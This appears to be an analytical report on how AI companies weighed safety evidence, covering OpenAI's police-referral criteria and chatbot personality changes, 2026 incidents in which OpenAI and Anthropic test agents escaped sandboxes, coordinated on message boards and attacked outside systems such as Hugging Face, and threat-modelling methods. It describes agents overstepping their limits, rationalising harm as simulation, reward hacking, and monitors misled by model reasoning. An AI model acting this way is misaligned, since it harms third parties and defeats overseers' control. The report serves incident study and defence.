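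| Rule for a referral | Real threats referred | Harmless users referred for each real threat referred |
|---|---|---|
| The user mentions all three details | 1 in 8 | 8 |
| The user mentions at least one | 7 in 8 | About 310 |

The strict rule misses most real threats, but the loose one reports hundreds of harmless people to the police for each real threat it catches. Human reviewers can do better than either rule by reading the whole conversation, but they still have to decide how much uncertainty to accept.

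OpenAI has loosened its criteria for referring accounts to police. O'Leary wrote that it did so because a user might not discuss the target, means and timing of planned violence, and that OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025 under the new criteria. She dated work on the criteria to "several months ago", which would put it before the shooting. Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* reports that the company did not answer when asked exactly when the changes took effect. If they took effect before the shooting, OpenAI could in principle have reviewed accounts it had already banned, but O'Leary does not mention such a review in her letter.

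OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in April, gave a fuller description. Trained staff review flagged conversations in context and send the more serious cases for deeper investigation using structured criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. The April statement was also firmer about contacting the police. It said that OpenAI notifies them when a risk is imminent and credible, while the earlier blog post that Al-Sibai quoted had said the company "may" refer an imminent threat to them.

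The two available measures also fit different threat models. Banning an account makes sense if the danger is that someone will use ChatGPT to cause harm. It does little if the person is dangerous regardless, because they can act without ChatGPT or, as happened here, open a second account. OpenAI found that account only after the attacker's name became public.

O'Leary attributes the new criteria to a corrected assumption about what people say before they commit violence. British Columbia's allegation suggests that reviewers and leaders had different priorities. They would have agreed that the threat was credible but disagreed about how much certainty justified a breach of privacy. Either explanation is consistent with some staff wanting to call the police. OpenAI's records from June 2025 might settle the question if they come out in court.

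### When a safeguard costs too much

Product evidence can also show that a safeguard is too strict. In 2026, Anthropic introduced auto mode in Claude Code. Users had been accepting nearly all of the approval prompts that interrupted their work, so Anthropic let a classifier handle most approvals. The acceptance rate was evidence about safety as well as the product. In a later test by Anthropic, auto mode stopped far more dangerous commands than people did, which supported the change. All of this evidence comes from Anthropic, and it doesn't show whether anyone inside the company objected.

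OpenAI also relaxed some of its restrictions in late 2025, on weaker evidence. In August it had made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT. GPT-5 validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. In October, the nonprofit Common Sense Media and Stanford psychiatrists found that it detected mental health problems better than GPT-4o but could not detect harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. But some users told OpenAI that the new model was colder and that they felt they had lost a friend.

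By mid-October, Altman was saying that the company had managed to "mitigate the serious mental health issues". Customers could now choose a personality for the chatbot, such as "friendly" or "quirky", and adults would soon be able to have erotic conversations. OpenAI announced this last change while it was still planning to ask a new council of outside experts how erotica might affect users' well-being.

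OpenAI prohibited adult content in 2021, after staff argued over Replika, an app whose users often fell in love with chatbots that ran on OpenAI's technology. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher, had tested the technology with questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. She thought it was risky to let Replika use it. Other employees argued that adults should be allowed to do what they wanted. The disagreement was at least partly about priorities, since someone who thinks adults are entitled to take a risk can accept that the risk is real and still oppose a ban.

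Users complained about GPT-5's manner, so their complaints aren't evidence that it refused legitimate work. One can still reasonably argue against making a chatbot colder for everyone to protect a few people. In OpenAI's sample, 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Even if the groups didn't overlap, there were about 450 other users for each user who showed any of these signs.

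Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI might be understating the danger, because studies have suggested that 5% to 15% of the population is prone to delusional thinking. At those rates, there would be only about 6 to 19 other users for each person at risk. The estimates measure different things, since many people prone to delusions will never show signs of them in a chatbot conversation. Someone who assumes that 0.22% of users are at risk could still reasonably favour a warmer default that someone who assumes 10% would reject, even if both cared equally about users' well-being.

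The product team also had commercial reasons to want a warmer chatbot. According to four employees with access to OpenAI's Slack, Turley declared a "Code Orange" in October. He wrote that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI could check Altman's claim about mental health by comparing rates of distress among similar users of the warmer and cooler personalities. The company was now looking for signs of distress, which it had not done when it tested HH.

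## How teams read the same warning sign differently

In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing got out of their test environments and into other organisations' systems without permission. Both companies later published accounts of what their staff had assumed, seen and decided. OpenAI's staff had noticed related behaviour at least three times in the seven weeks before its agents broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic's models first reached real systems in January, and nobody at the company noticed until July.

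### What OpenAI's staff saw

In August, OpenAI published a technical report on the Hugging Face break-in, which took place between 11 and 13 July. The agents responsible were taking cybersecurity evaluations such as ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. The report's timeline includes several points at which staff could have stepped in:

| Date in 2026 | What staff saw | What they did |
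|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents going online when they weren't allowed to | OpenAI reports no action |
| 27 June | On-call staff traced a security alert to agents in an ExploitGym run that were using a message board | They advised that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | After a shared service failed, responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of it | They opened a security incident and took the service offline |
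| 7 July | A rebuilt version of the service was running | OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a security incident | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led responders to Hugging Face credentials that the agents had collected | OpenAI stopped the evaluations and told Hugging Face |

OpenAI doesn't name the team that noticed the behaviour in May or describe how the team classified it. Metz and Stone write in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that OpenAI knew by late May. It is safer to say that one team knew, because the report doesn't show whether that team told anyone who could stop the tests.

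The team may have thought it was looking at cheating, which is common when developers train and test models. OpenAI writes that most of the cheating it sees involves finding answers on public websites or in old versions of a program. A researcher who saw an agent go online for an answer might therefore discard the score and repair the task, while a security engineer would be more likely to ask how the agent got past the network controls.

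On 27 June, the on-call staff knew the activity came from a hacking test, which may have made it seem less alarming. Suppose one such run in 100 has gone out of bounds, and suspicious network activity is only 1.5 times as likely in those runs as in ordinary ones. The alert then raises the chance that this run is out of bounds from 1% to about 1.5%. If an escape would be 20 times as bad as a needless stop, the staff should stop the run once the chance reaches about 5%, so the alert alone would not justify stopping it.

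But the staff had also found the message board, and OpenAI meant these agents to work in isolation. If a shared message board is 100 times as likely in a run that has gone out of bounds as in one that hasn't, the chance that this run has gone out of bounds rises to about 60%, and the staff should stop it. Someone who considered the board a harmless curiosity would still estimate about 1.5%. OpenAI doesn't give the staff's reasons, so outsiders can't tell whether they thought this way.

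By 5 July, an outage had made the problem hard to ignore. The responders treated it as a break-in. They revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the routes the agents had used and reported the flaw to the software's maker. On-call staff had found the message board eight days earlier, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about it or understand why it mattered that agents were communicating with one another.

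This resembles what Vaughan found at NASA, where what one group knew did not reach the people making a decision elsewhere. The repairs on 5 and 6 July closed one way out, but the flaw they fixed was only part of the problem. OpenAI restarted the evaluations on 7 July, and agents were online again the next day.

When OpenAI's staff contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, they thought OpenAI might be a victim of the attack and did not suspect their own agents. The alert on 19 July did not at first lead them to connect the agents to the attack. Responders made the connection the next day, when Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials they had found.

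*OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) concludes that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes only that, in hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Hindsight makes the signs look clearer than they were, but that doesn't fully excuse the decision of 27 June, because the staff had already connected the alert with the message board.

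### Which threats the controls covered

OpenAI had considered that an agent might try to go online. According to its report, the safeguards addressed uncontrolled outbound traffic, connections to prohibited destinations, and poor visibility into what each model did on the network. The company balanced these risks against usefulness, since some tests needed software packages or limited browsing.

The controls seem to have assumed that each agent would work alone. OpenAI now advises other organisations to stop assuming that a sophisticated cyber operation will face the same limits on attention and coordination as individual human attackers. Agents can share discoveries and build on one another's progress, so a flaw that would have helped one agent for a few hours could help hundreds of agents.

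The tests also gave agents a reason to look for a way out. ExploitGym had said that some of its tasks might be impossible, and OpenAI later found that 198 of the 898 had never been solved by any model. These tasks, about 22% of the total, made up 93% of those the agents discussed on the message board. Someone who only wants to measure ability would see an impossible task as a minor nuisance, since it lowers every model's score equally, but someone responsible for containment would see it as a hazard, because a persistent agent that can't succeed by permitted means may try others.

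OpenAI also had a system that checks models' written reasoning and actions for signs of misbehaviour, but had used it mainly to monitor employees' use of coding agents rather than research runs. The report doesn't explain this choice. A likely reason is that coding agents work on the company's real code, while staff expected the sandbox to contain a model under test. Mowshowitz's *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace* quotes the journalist Harry Booth as saying that models under evaluation ran on a separate system that OpenAI did not monitor by default.

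If that was the reasoning, the monitoring depended on the sandbox, so the company was least likely to be watching when the sandbox failed. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI expanded that monitoring after it knew what to look for, and the estimate assumes that whoever received the alert would have reacted differently from the on-call staff in June.

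### Safeguards that customers had and researchers did not

OpenAI's product teams already had safeguards against agents that exceed their instructions. Codex, the company's coding agent, has standing instructions to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions, software that controls how the model uses its tools, and an optional Auto-review mode. The models in the July tests had none of these safeguards.

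After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model would compromise systems outside the scope of a test. In preliminary experiments, the production instructions and tooling could reduce that rate to less than 1% of the rate under the short, general instructions that researchers normally use. OpenAI also ran Auto-review on records of the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record.

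The 1% figure is relative to a starting rate that OpenAI doesn't give. The number of agents also matters, and OpenAI started tens of thousands in these experiments. Suppose 5% of 20,000 agents compromise an outside system under the short instructions. That would be 1,000 agents. At 1% of that rate there would still be 10, and if the agents could share what they found, one might be enough. The production safeguards would have made the incident much less likely, but OpenAI would still have needed a secure sandbox.

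OpenAI had a good reason to leave out some of these safeguards. It wanted to test the models' full capabilities, and the classifiers it uses for customers would have blocked the hacking tasks. The model that did most of the damage was a research prototype OpenAI never intended to release, so a team thinking about customers had little reason to safeguard it.

The case for leaving out the instructions is weaker, because a model can try as hard as possible to solve a task while obeying a rule about which systems it may touch. Anthropic now asks outside organisations that run cyber evaluations without its usual safeguards to state the permitted targets and network limits in every prompt, so it presumably doesn't expect those limits to ruin the measurement.

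### An open connection at Anthropic

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own records for anything similar and stopped its cyber evaluations the same day. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports three incidents in 141,006 test runs in which Claude models reached the internet and gained access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic managed to contact two of them, and neither had noticed.

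The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a piece of secret text. Anthropic's partner, Irregular, had built the test environment. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the environment had a working internet connection, and neither company knew.

In its prompt, Anthropic told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access but set no limits on where it could search. Models that found real systems mostly treated them as part of the exercise. In one case, the fictional company had the same name as a real one.

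Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. The company now recommends telling a model "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The latter statement was false, and it may have led the models to doubt that the systems they saw were real. An instruction would have applied whether or not the connection was open.

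Anthropic also explained that nobody had been more careful because a test with only fictional scenarios "may appear to be low-risk". The evaluations ran on separate machines with no access to Anthropic's sensitive systems or customers' data. A team that asked what the company could lose would have found very little, but the models could still harm other people.

### The security drive of spring 2026

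Only a few months earlier, in early April, Anthropic's security team had begun a company-wide drive to improve security that took priority over other work, including research where necessary. Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer.

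In Anthropic's threat model, its new Mythos models were valuable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, its employees were using far more autonomous agents, and its infrastructure was growing quickly. The company therefore reduced the number of accounts with standing access to model weights, blocked outbound traffic from its computing clusters by default, and tightened its sandboxes.

None of this covered an environment that another company had built. Anthropic writes that the drive missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". It had monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but generally reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards. Like OpenAI, it had a system for monitoring internal coding agents and gave research tests less attention.

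Anthropic's staff also misread some warnings about training. The company trains its models partly in practice environments, which set a task and reward success. If an environment is faulty, a model may learn that cheating is rewarded. In February, staff noticed signs of this in one model and discarded three days of training. In April, Anthropic paused all changes to these environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for problems.

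Automated monitors flagged suspicious environments, and people decided how to handle each flag. Reviewers sometimes dismissed valid flags as false alarms, so faulty environments stayed in training for longer than they should have. Anthropic doesn't report how often this happened. By spring, its staff were producing environments faster than its systems could check them, so the reviewers may have been short of time as well as too sceptical.

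These flags were about training, and none was a warning that a test had an open connection. But Anthropic suspects that faulty training environments contributed to the models' behaviour. To test this, it trained a model on 80 environments in which models had cheated or could have cheated. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face incident, that model carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while eight ordinary Claude models never did. The experiment used a much higher share of faulty environments than normal training would, so it doesn't show how much harm the reviewers' mistakes did.

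### How Anthropic changed its interpretation

On 30 July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to misalignment. The models had written in their reasoning that they were in a simulation, and the company largely accepted that they believed this. On 9 September, Anthropic withdrew that interpretation and conceded that it had been too confident about the models' beliefs when its only evidence was their own statements.

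The company had meanwhile tested those statements. Its researchers restarted the models from points in the middle of the incidents and changed the evidence they saw. With clearer evidence that the systems were real, one model, Claude Mythos 5, acknowledged possible harm more often but did not meaningfully change what it did next. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model, shown the same evidence without the earlier conversation, were much more likely to recognise that the systems were real.

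Anthropic now describes two kinds of misalignment in these incidents. The models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and they were willing to risk harm to complete a narrow task. The degree of misalignment varied. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was a permitted target. It usually attacked less when researchers added clues that it had no authorisation.

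One of Anthropic's automated monitors made much the same mistake as the company's investigators. When Anthropic ran the monitor on the Mythos 5 incident, it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's reasoning described the environment as simulated. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50%. The classifier in auto mode, which doesn't receive the agent's explanations, would have blocked 66% of the actions in this incident but only 7% in another, so hiding the reasoning doesn't solve the problem by itself.

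A separate incident supports the later interpretation. In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for an evaluation, and the model tried to attack a real software project. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that AISI later told the model repeatedly that its targets were real people unrelated to the test, and that the model often continued. In Anthropic's replays from one point in the incident, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models.

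Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic trained two versions of it, one of which included early exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible. The version without the exercises did slightly worse on alignment tests. This was a small warning sign, but the difference was no larger than the normal variation between runs. There was also weak evidence that the exercises made the model lazy. Anthropic released the version without them, which employees had found much more usable.

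An alignment researcher could have taken the small drop as a reason to wait, while a product manager could reasonably have called it noise. Anthropic now thinks leaving out the exercises was a mistake, and later experiments suggest that the exercises reduce the kind of biased reasoning it found in the incidents. The two versions also differed in how training treated unnecessary questions to the user, so the original comparison could not isolate the effect of the exercises.

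Anthropic's first count of the incidents was incomplete because its July search missed a set of test runs with internet access. Staff found these runs in August while preparing records for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The runs included a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

### Employees who warned OpenAI

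Frenkel, Volz and Freedman reported in the New York Times at the end of September that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives months before the Hugging Face attack. The employees warned that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said that OpenAI added no security measures in response. The full article is available as DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*.

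Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, said the company takes security concerns seriously and has internal channels for raising them. He said it had slowed some AI development and was strengthening security in research and testing, but acknowledged "a need to move faster". In the article's account, he didn't dispute that the executives wrote what the employees described.

The Times reporters saw messages between employees and executives, so their account is better evidence than memory alone. The claim that nothing changed comes from the employees, who may not have known about every measure the company took. The article also doesn't show how specific the emails were. The Times discloses that it is suing OpenAI over copyright. But OpenAI's own report later identified too little monitoring of research runs as a weakness, roughly the problem the employees had described.

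Pusateri also said that OpenAI acted immediately on flaws that outside researchers reported. Patrick Wardle, an analyst at the Objective-See Foundation, a nonprofit that studies security and privacy, gave a different account. In September he reported a flaw that could expose a user's private chats on a compromised device. He said the report stalled in the bug bounty programme until he contacted friends at the company and its security chief. They responded well, and OpenAI fixed the flaw.

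Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) cites five people who said staff had warned OpenAI's leaders and board about lax controls even before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. The staff said outsiders, including foreign governments, could obtain sensitive information about the company's technology. Some of them concluded that management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security.

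UA.News' *OpenAI employees warned of security gaps for years* also reports that employees worried about how much of the company's code their colleagues could read. OpenAI responded that it keeps its most sensitive work in separate, tightly controlled stores. One source said a senior product executive moved a quarter of his division's engineers to security work in August.

Protecting code from spies and monitoring a model during a test are different tasks, so these warnings together don't show that OpenAI ignored the same problem for years. OpenAI could have acted on every warning about foreign governments and still have left its research runs unwatched, much as Anthropic did after its security drive. The two sets of warnings are more similar on priorities, because employees in both cases believed that competition or release dates had come first.

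### Premises, deadlines or a configuration error

A configuration error explains how Anthropic's models got online. All four incidents in its own evaluations took place in environments from the same partner, and Anthropic believes none would have happened if the environments had been isolated. A configuration error explains what happened at OpenAI less well, because its agents exploited flaws that neither OpenAI nor the software's maker knew about. OpenAI made some questionable choices, such as giving many research runs the same credentials, but it could have configured the service exactly as planned and still lost control of it.

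A configuration error also cannot explain what people did after they saw a warning. OpenAI repaired a serious fault in early July, and its agents were online again within days. In September, it disclosed that new safeguards had failed to keep its latest model off the internet.

The one strong piece of evidence for deadline pressure is the executives' reply to the employees' emails. If the article describes the exchange accurately, employees raised a specific concern about monitoring and executives replied with a release date. But the emails came months before the attack and do not show why the on-call staff let the run continue on 27 June. OpenAI resumed testing on 7 July, two days after it discovered the compromise, which could reflect haste or a sincere belief that the repair had worked.

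Pressure is a weaker explanation for why Anthropic's spring security drive left out third-party evaluations. The company paused most new features and reassigned 150 engineers, so it was willing to accept delay for the sake of security. Most likely, its staff did not think of the evaluations as dangerous. Pressure may have mattered more in the choice between the two versions of Mythos 5, where usability was an explicit reason.

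Differing premises explain these omissions better. People who expected outside attackers protected weights and code, while those who expected coding agents to misbehave monitored them. Both companies appear to have treated a hacking test as safe because it was only a test. On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff had the relevant facts and the authority to give advice, so their decision probably depended on how dangerous they thought communication between agents was.

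This explanation has its own weakness, because almost any failure can be redescribed as a mistaken assumption. It would be more convincing if documents from before the incidents showed people stating these premises. Anthropic's remark about fictional scenarios and OpenAI's list of the threats it had considered both came after the incidents. The employees' emails came before, and they show that at least two people at OpenAI did not share the premise that testing needed little monitoring. Once the executives had read those emails, an unexamined assumption could no longer fully explain their inaction. They either disagreed with the warning or gave the schedule more weight.

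### What the companies' accounts leave out

Most of the evidence about decisions comes from the companies that made them, and both had reasons to be careful. By the time OpenAI published its report, Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed the company, attorneys general in other states had asked it to preserve documents, and it had hired outside lawyers for the investigation. The report describes the agents' actions almost minute by minute in places, but covers the June decision in one sentence.

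Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that OpenAI's postmortem includes essentially none of the employees' reasoning. OpenAI says the postmortem focuses on technical lessons and that it is still reviewing how it responds to alignment incidents. It has also promised clearer rules for escalating such incidents, which suggests that the old rules left some doubt about who should decide.

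Anthropic had little to gain by retracting its first interpretation or by admitting that it had dropped useful training exercises, so those statements deserve more trust than its claim that its other efforts may have prevented worse incidents. That claim is plausible but much harder to check.

Independent investigators have examined OpenAI's agents more closely than they have examined its staff. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at the company's offices, during which OpenAI gave the investigators more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. Two of the three work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, and OpenAI did not pay them. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. They did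 not examine OpenAI's own investigation or see its report before publication.

OpenAI writes that the agents were trying to find solutions to their tasks online. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, since many of them were already confident that their tasks were impossible. A company that accepted only OpenAI's account might hide the answers better but fail to address the agents' main reason for attacking.

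METR's agreement with Anthropic goes further, covering the four incidents and allowing METR to question employees, who may share confidential information. In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to that of its own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They may publish without Anthropic's approval, apart from limited redactions. METR's first report under this access appeared on 5 November, but The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* notes that it is separate from the probe into the incidents. That probe can include interviews with the people who ran the tests, which the investigation at OpenAI did not attempt.

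## Methods for bringing hidden assumptions into the open

OpenAI and Anthropic explained many of the premises behind their hacking tests only after those premises had failed. Several methods, mostly from computer security and safety engineering, are designed to get premises written down earlier. Their starting points include a diagram of the system, an imagined attacker and a set of numerical estimates.

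### Working through a diagram

The simplest method is a meeting that follows the four questions in the *Threat Modeling Manifesto*. *Threat modeling state of practice in Dutch organizations* (Verreydt, Yskout and colleagues, 2024) describes how large organisations usually run one. Developers, a product owner and an architect attend, with a facilitator from the security team. They draw the system, list what could go wrong and discuss countermeasures. The facilitator then writes a report with the diagram, the threats and recommendations.

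For the coding agent, a developer might draw an arrow from the web to the agent, and somebody might ask who can edit the pages it reads. But the method depends on somebody asking, because none of the four questions is about what the participants take for granted. People who are absent can't object either. In the Dutch organisations, incident responders, who know which weaknesses attackers actually use, rarely had time to attend.

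STRIDE gives analysts six prompts in place of the open question "What can go wrong?" The prompts are spoofing (pretending to be someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying an action afterwards), information disclosure, denial of service, and elevation of privilege (gaining rights one shouldn't have). *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues) explains the version that goes through a system element by element. The analysts draw a data flow diagram of the system's processes, data stores, outside parties and the flows between them. They then use a table to look up which prompts apply to each kind of element. An outside party needs two, a data flow three and a process all six. For each pairing of element and prompt, the analysts think up attacks and discuss whether they are feasible. They then rank the threats by likelihood and impact.

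A small diagram of the coding agent might have two outside parties, two processes, two data stores that need three prompts each, and six data flows. That is already 40 combinations to consider (4 + 12 + 6 + 18). Analysts will look for reasons to skip some, and an assumption such as "the network is encrypted" removes several at once. STRIDE also directs attention to attackers, so a team could finish all 40 without discussing an agent that misreads an instruction.

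### Starting from a person, a command or a failure

An attacker persona is a short profile of someone who might cause harm. The team uses past incidents and abuse reports to give this person an aim, a level of access, skills and a budget. A team member then goes through the product as that person, noting which safeguard would stop them and why. This produces a list of possible attacks and of the assumptions about the attacker that each safeguard relies on.

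If the persona is a contractor at a customer's firm who has a valid login and a month left to work, the sandbox does little against them, and the security team has to admit that it trusts customers' staff. Personas are limited because teams tend to invent the attackers they already fear. Writing one persona for each group the company trusts, including its own engineers, partly corrects for this.

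System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson and colleagues developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, doesn't need an attacker. It treats accidents as failures of control, and has four steps:

1. State the losses to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them.
2. Draw who or what controls each process, with the commands they give and the feedback they receive.
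3. For each command, ask whether harm could follow from giving it, from not giving it, from giving it at the wrong time, or from stopping it too soon or too late.
4. Work out how each of these could happen, including what the controller would have to believe wrongly.

In the coding agent, the customer is one of the controllers because they approve or refuse the agent's commands. Approving the deletion of a database is harmful if there is no other copy. A customer might approve it believing that the AI company makes a backup every night, while the company's engineers believe that customers make their own. STPA can find this mismatch even though nobody is malicious. The team ends up with a list of unsafe commands and their causes, which it can turn into requirements. However, the method takes a lot of time and gives no probabilities, and the drawing will be wrong if nobody present knows how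 the departments really work.

A pre-mortem is a quick way to bring hidden assumptions into the open. The psychologist Gary Klein described it in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2007 as an exercise for a team that already has a plan. The leader announces that the plan has failed badly. Everyone spends a few minutes alone writing down reasons, and the group then hears them one at a time. People can raise doubts without seeming disloyal, because the leader has asked for reasons the plan failed.

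For the coding agent, the leader might announce that 50 customers have had their access tokens stolen. One person might write that support staff reset passwords for anyone who phoned, which would reveal that several safeguards assume the account holder is genuine. The reasons people list depend heavily on the failure the leader chooses. Few people imagining stolen tokens will think of customers who switched off the safeguards out of annoyance, so it makes sense to repeat the exercise with a different failure.

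### Separate estimates

In a meeting, the first or most senior speaker can influence everyone else. Tuma and Van Der Lee cite evidence of groupthink in safety analysis sessions, which suggests that participants don't contribute their knowledge equally. The Delphi method, which RAND researchers developed in the 1950s, reduces this problem by collecting estimates before the experts hear one another's views. A coordinator sends every expert the same question, collects their answers and reasons privately, circulates a summary without names, and asks for revised answers. Some versions add a discussion between rounds.

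Suppose the coordinator asks how likely it is that someone will steal a customer's tokens through the coding agent next year. A security engineer answers 10% and a product manager answers 1%. Their reasons show that the engineer counted every token that left the network, while the manager counted only thefts that customers had reported. After the coordinator defines theft as any token that leaves without permission, the answers change to 9% and 6%, so most of the disagreement came from the wording of the question.

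Answers can also converge because people give way to the majority, so the coordinator should keep the answers from the first round as well as the last. Comparing estimates won't reveal a mistaken premise that all the experts share.

### A register of assumptions

People will forget the premises these methods uncover unless someone records them. *A descriptive study of assumptions in STRIDE security threat modeling* (Van Landuyt and Joosen, 2021) describes a template by Adam Shostack, who has written a widely used book on threat modelling. Teams can use it to record each assumption, the impact if it is wrong, whom to talk to and who is following it up.

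An AI company could extend this template into a register that covers all its teams. The inputs are the premises from workshops, design documents and past incidents. For each one, the team writes a statement specific enough to turn out false and gives it a single owner. The owner records the evidence, a confidence level and the safeguards that would be weaker if the premise were wrong, and names an event that would reopen the question. An illustrative register for the coding agent might begin like this:

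| Premise | Owner | Evidence | Confidence | Safeguards that depend on it | Event that reopens it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' staff don't steal tokens through the agent | Security | No reports in a year, but nobody has searched the logs | 70% | The sandbox, and the rule that a user's instruction counts as authorisation | A confirmed theft by a customer's employee |
| At most 1 request in 10,000 is harmful | Misuse prevention | Reviewers found one harmful request in a random 20,000 | 60% | The classifier's cut-off | More than four harmful requests in a new sample of 20,000 |
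| Customers approve most prompts without reading them | Product | Customers accept over 90% of prompts, usually within two seconds | 85% | The classifier that replaced most prompts | A redesign of the prompts |
| Customers read the agent's code changes before running them | Security | Ten customers said so in interviews | 75% | Human review, the only check on edits within a project | A customer runs a harmful change that nobody had read |
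| The agent can't alter its own logs | Alignment | A design document that predates the current logging software | 80% | Monitoring and incident investigations | Any change to the logging software |

The confidence column makes weak evidence easier to notice. Finding one harmful request in 20,000 suggests a rate well below the limit in the second row. But with only one case, the true rate could easily be several times higher, so 60% confidence is reasonable. The problem in the last row is that the evidence concerns software the company no longer uses.

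### A contradiction between two entries

The third and fourth premises are hard to reconcile. The product team replaced most of the approval prompts because it thinks customers don't read them, while the security team lets the agent edit project files unchecked because it thinks customers do read the edits. Each premise could look reasonable in its own team's design document, and the conflict becomes obvious only when someone compares the two. Anthropic's auto mode depends on a similar pair of premises.

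Both premises might still be true, because people may take more care when reading a finished piece of code than when answering a prompt that interrupts other work. The company could test this by inserting an obvious but harmless error into 200 code changes, with customers' consent, and counting how many errors customers notice before running the code. If they catch 180, both premises can be true. If they catch only 40, human review is a weak safeguard and the company needs another check on edits.

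Sorting the register by subject, such as customers, the agent or the network, makes contradictions easier to find, because two teams seldom describe the same thing in the same words. The register still contains only premises that somebody has noticed, and it will go out of date unless people maintain it. In the Dutch organisations, threat modelling remained mostly a one-time activity, and follow-up often depended on the team and the product owner's priorities. It would help to message the owner automatically when some of the events in the last column occur, such as an engineer changing the logging software.

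Making the register compulsory could backfire. Most of the Dutch participants wanted developers to do threat modelling because the developers themselves found it useful, and expected a strict requirement to turn it into box-ticking. One thought people facing compliance rules would stop writing things down.

### Interviews in Dutch organisations

Between August 2022 and February 2023, Verreydt and colleagues held ten interviews with 13 people who worked in security at seven organisations. Each organisation had thousands of employees, and they operated in sectors such as energy, finance and transport.

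The participants valued threat modelling for finding threats, and many also valued it for teaching developers to think about security. In one case, threat modelling during procurement later prevented a ransomware attack. But most participants found the results difficult to interpret. One warned that two teams could read the same threat model differently. Another was more concerned that a team would assume somebody else was dealing with a problem. Participants also described teams that acted without considering others' earlier decisions.

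*Threat modeling in Dutch organizations* (Sion, Verreydt and Yskout, 2023), a longer report on the same interviews, notes that the participants had no common definition of threat modelling. Some emphasised attackers, and others the assets that need protection. A company could therefore hold many sessions without its teams asking the same questions.

Most of these participants advocated threat modelling, and the Dutch government's cyber security centre, which sponsored the research, supplied the contacts. The sample included no organisation that had tried the practice and given it up. One participant admitted that its effectiveness was "an article of faith", because nobody can really measure security.

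Verreydt and colleagues also summarise two studies of agile projects, in which small teams build software in short cycles. One followed a company with five such projects as it adopted STRIDE, and found that it had difficulties similar to those in the Dutch interviews. The other, *Adopting threat modelling in agile software development projects* (2022) by Bernsmed, Cruzes and colleagues, combined the results of four studies. It found that developers were again the main participants and that threat modelling needed to fit better into the development process. AI companies also change their products often, so the results of a session that takes days will be out of date sooner. One Dutch participant found STRIDE cumbersome in an agile cycle.

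### New York City Cyber Command

The best evidence that threat modelling leads to action comes from New York City's cyber defence organisation. *The Battle for New York* describes how Stevens, Votipka and colleagues taught a method called Center of Gravity to 25 of the organisation's 67 staff in 2017. Each participant identified the asset their work most depended on, listed what it needed to function, considered who or what could take those things away, and wrote a plan to protect them.

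After an hour of group training, each participant applied the method to their own job in an individual session that took 37 minutes on average. Together they proposed 147 protective measures. By their own account, about a third were new and another third would improve existing defences. Thirty days later, 21 of the 25 participants reported having implemented at least one.

After 120 days, Stevens and colleagues checked the results of three measures in the organisation's records:

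| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| A second login step for 80 accounts | Stopped attempts to hijack five privileged accounts |
| Monitoring software on 1,331 more machines | Detected 541 intrusion attempts, which staff could then respond to |
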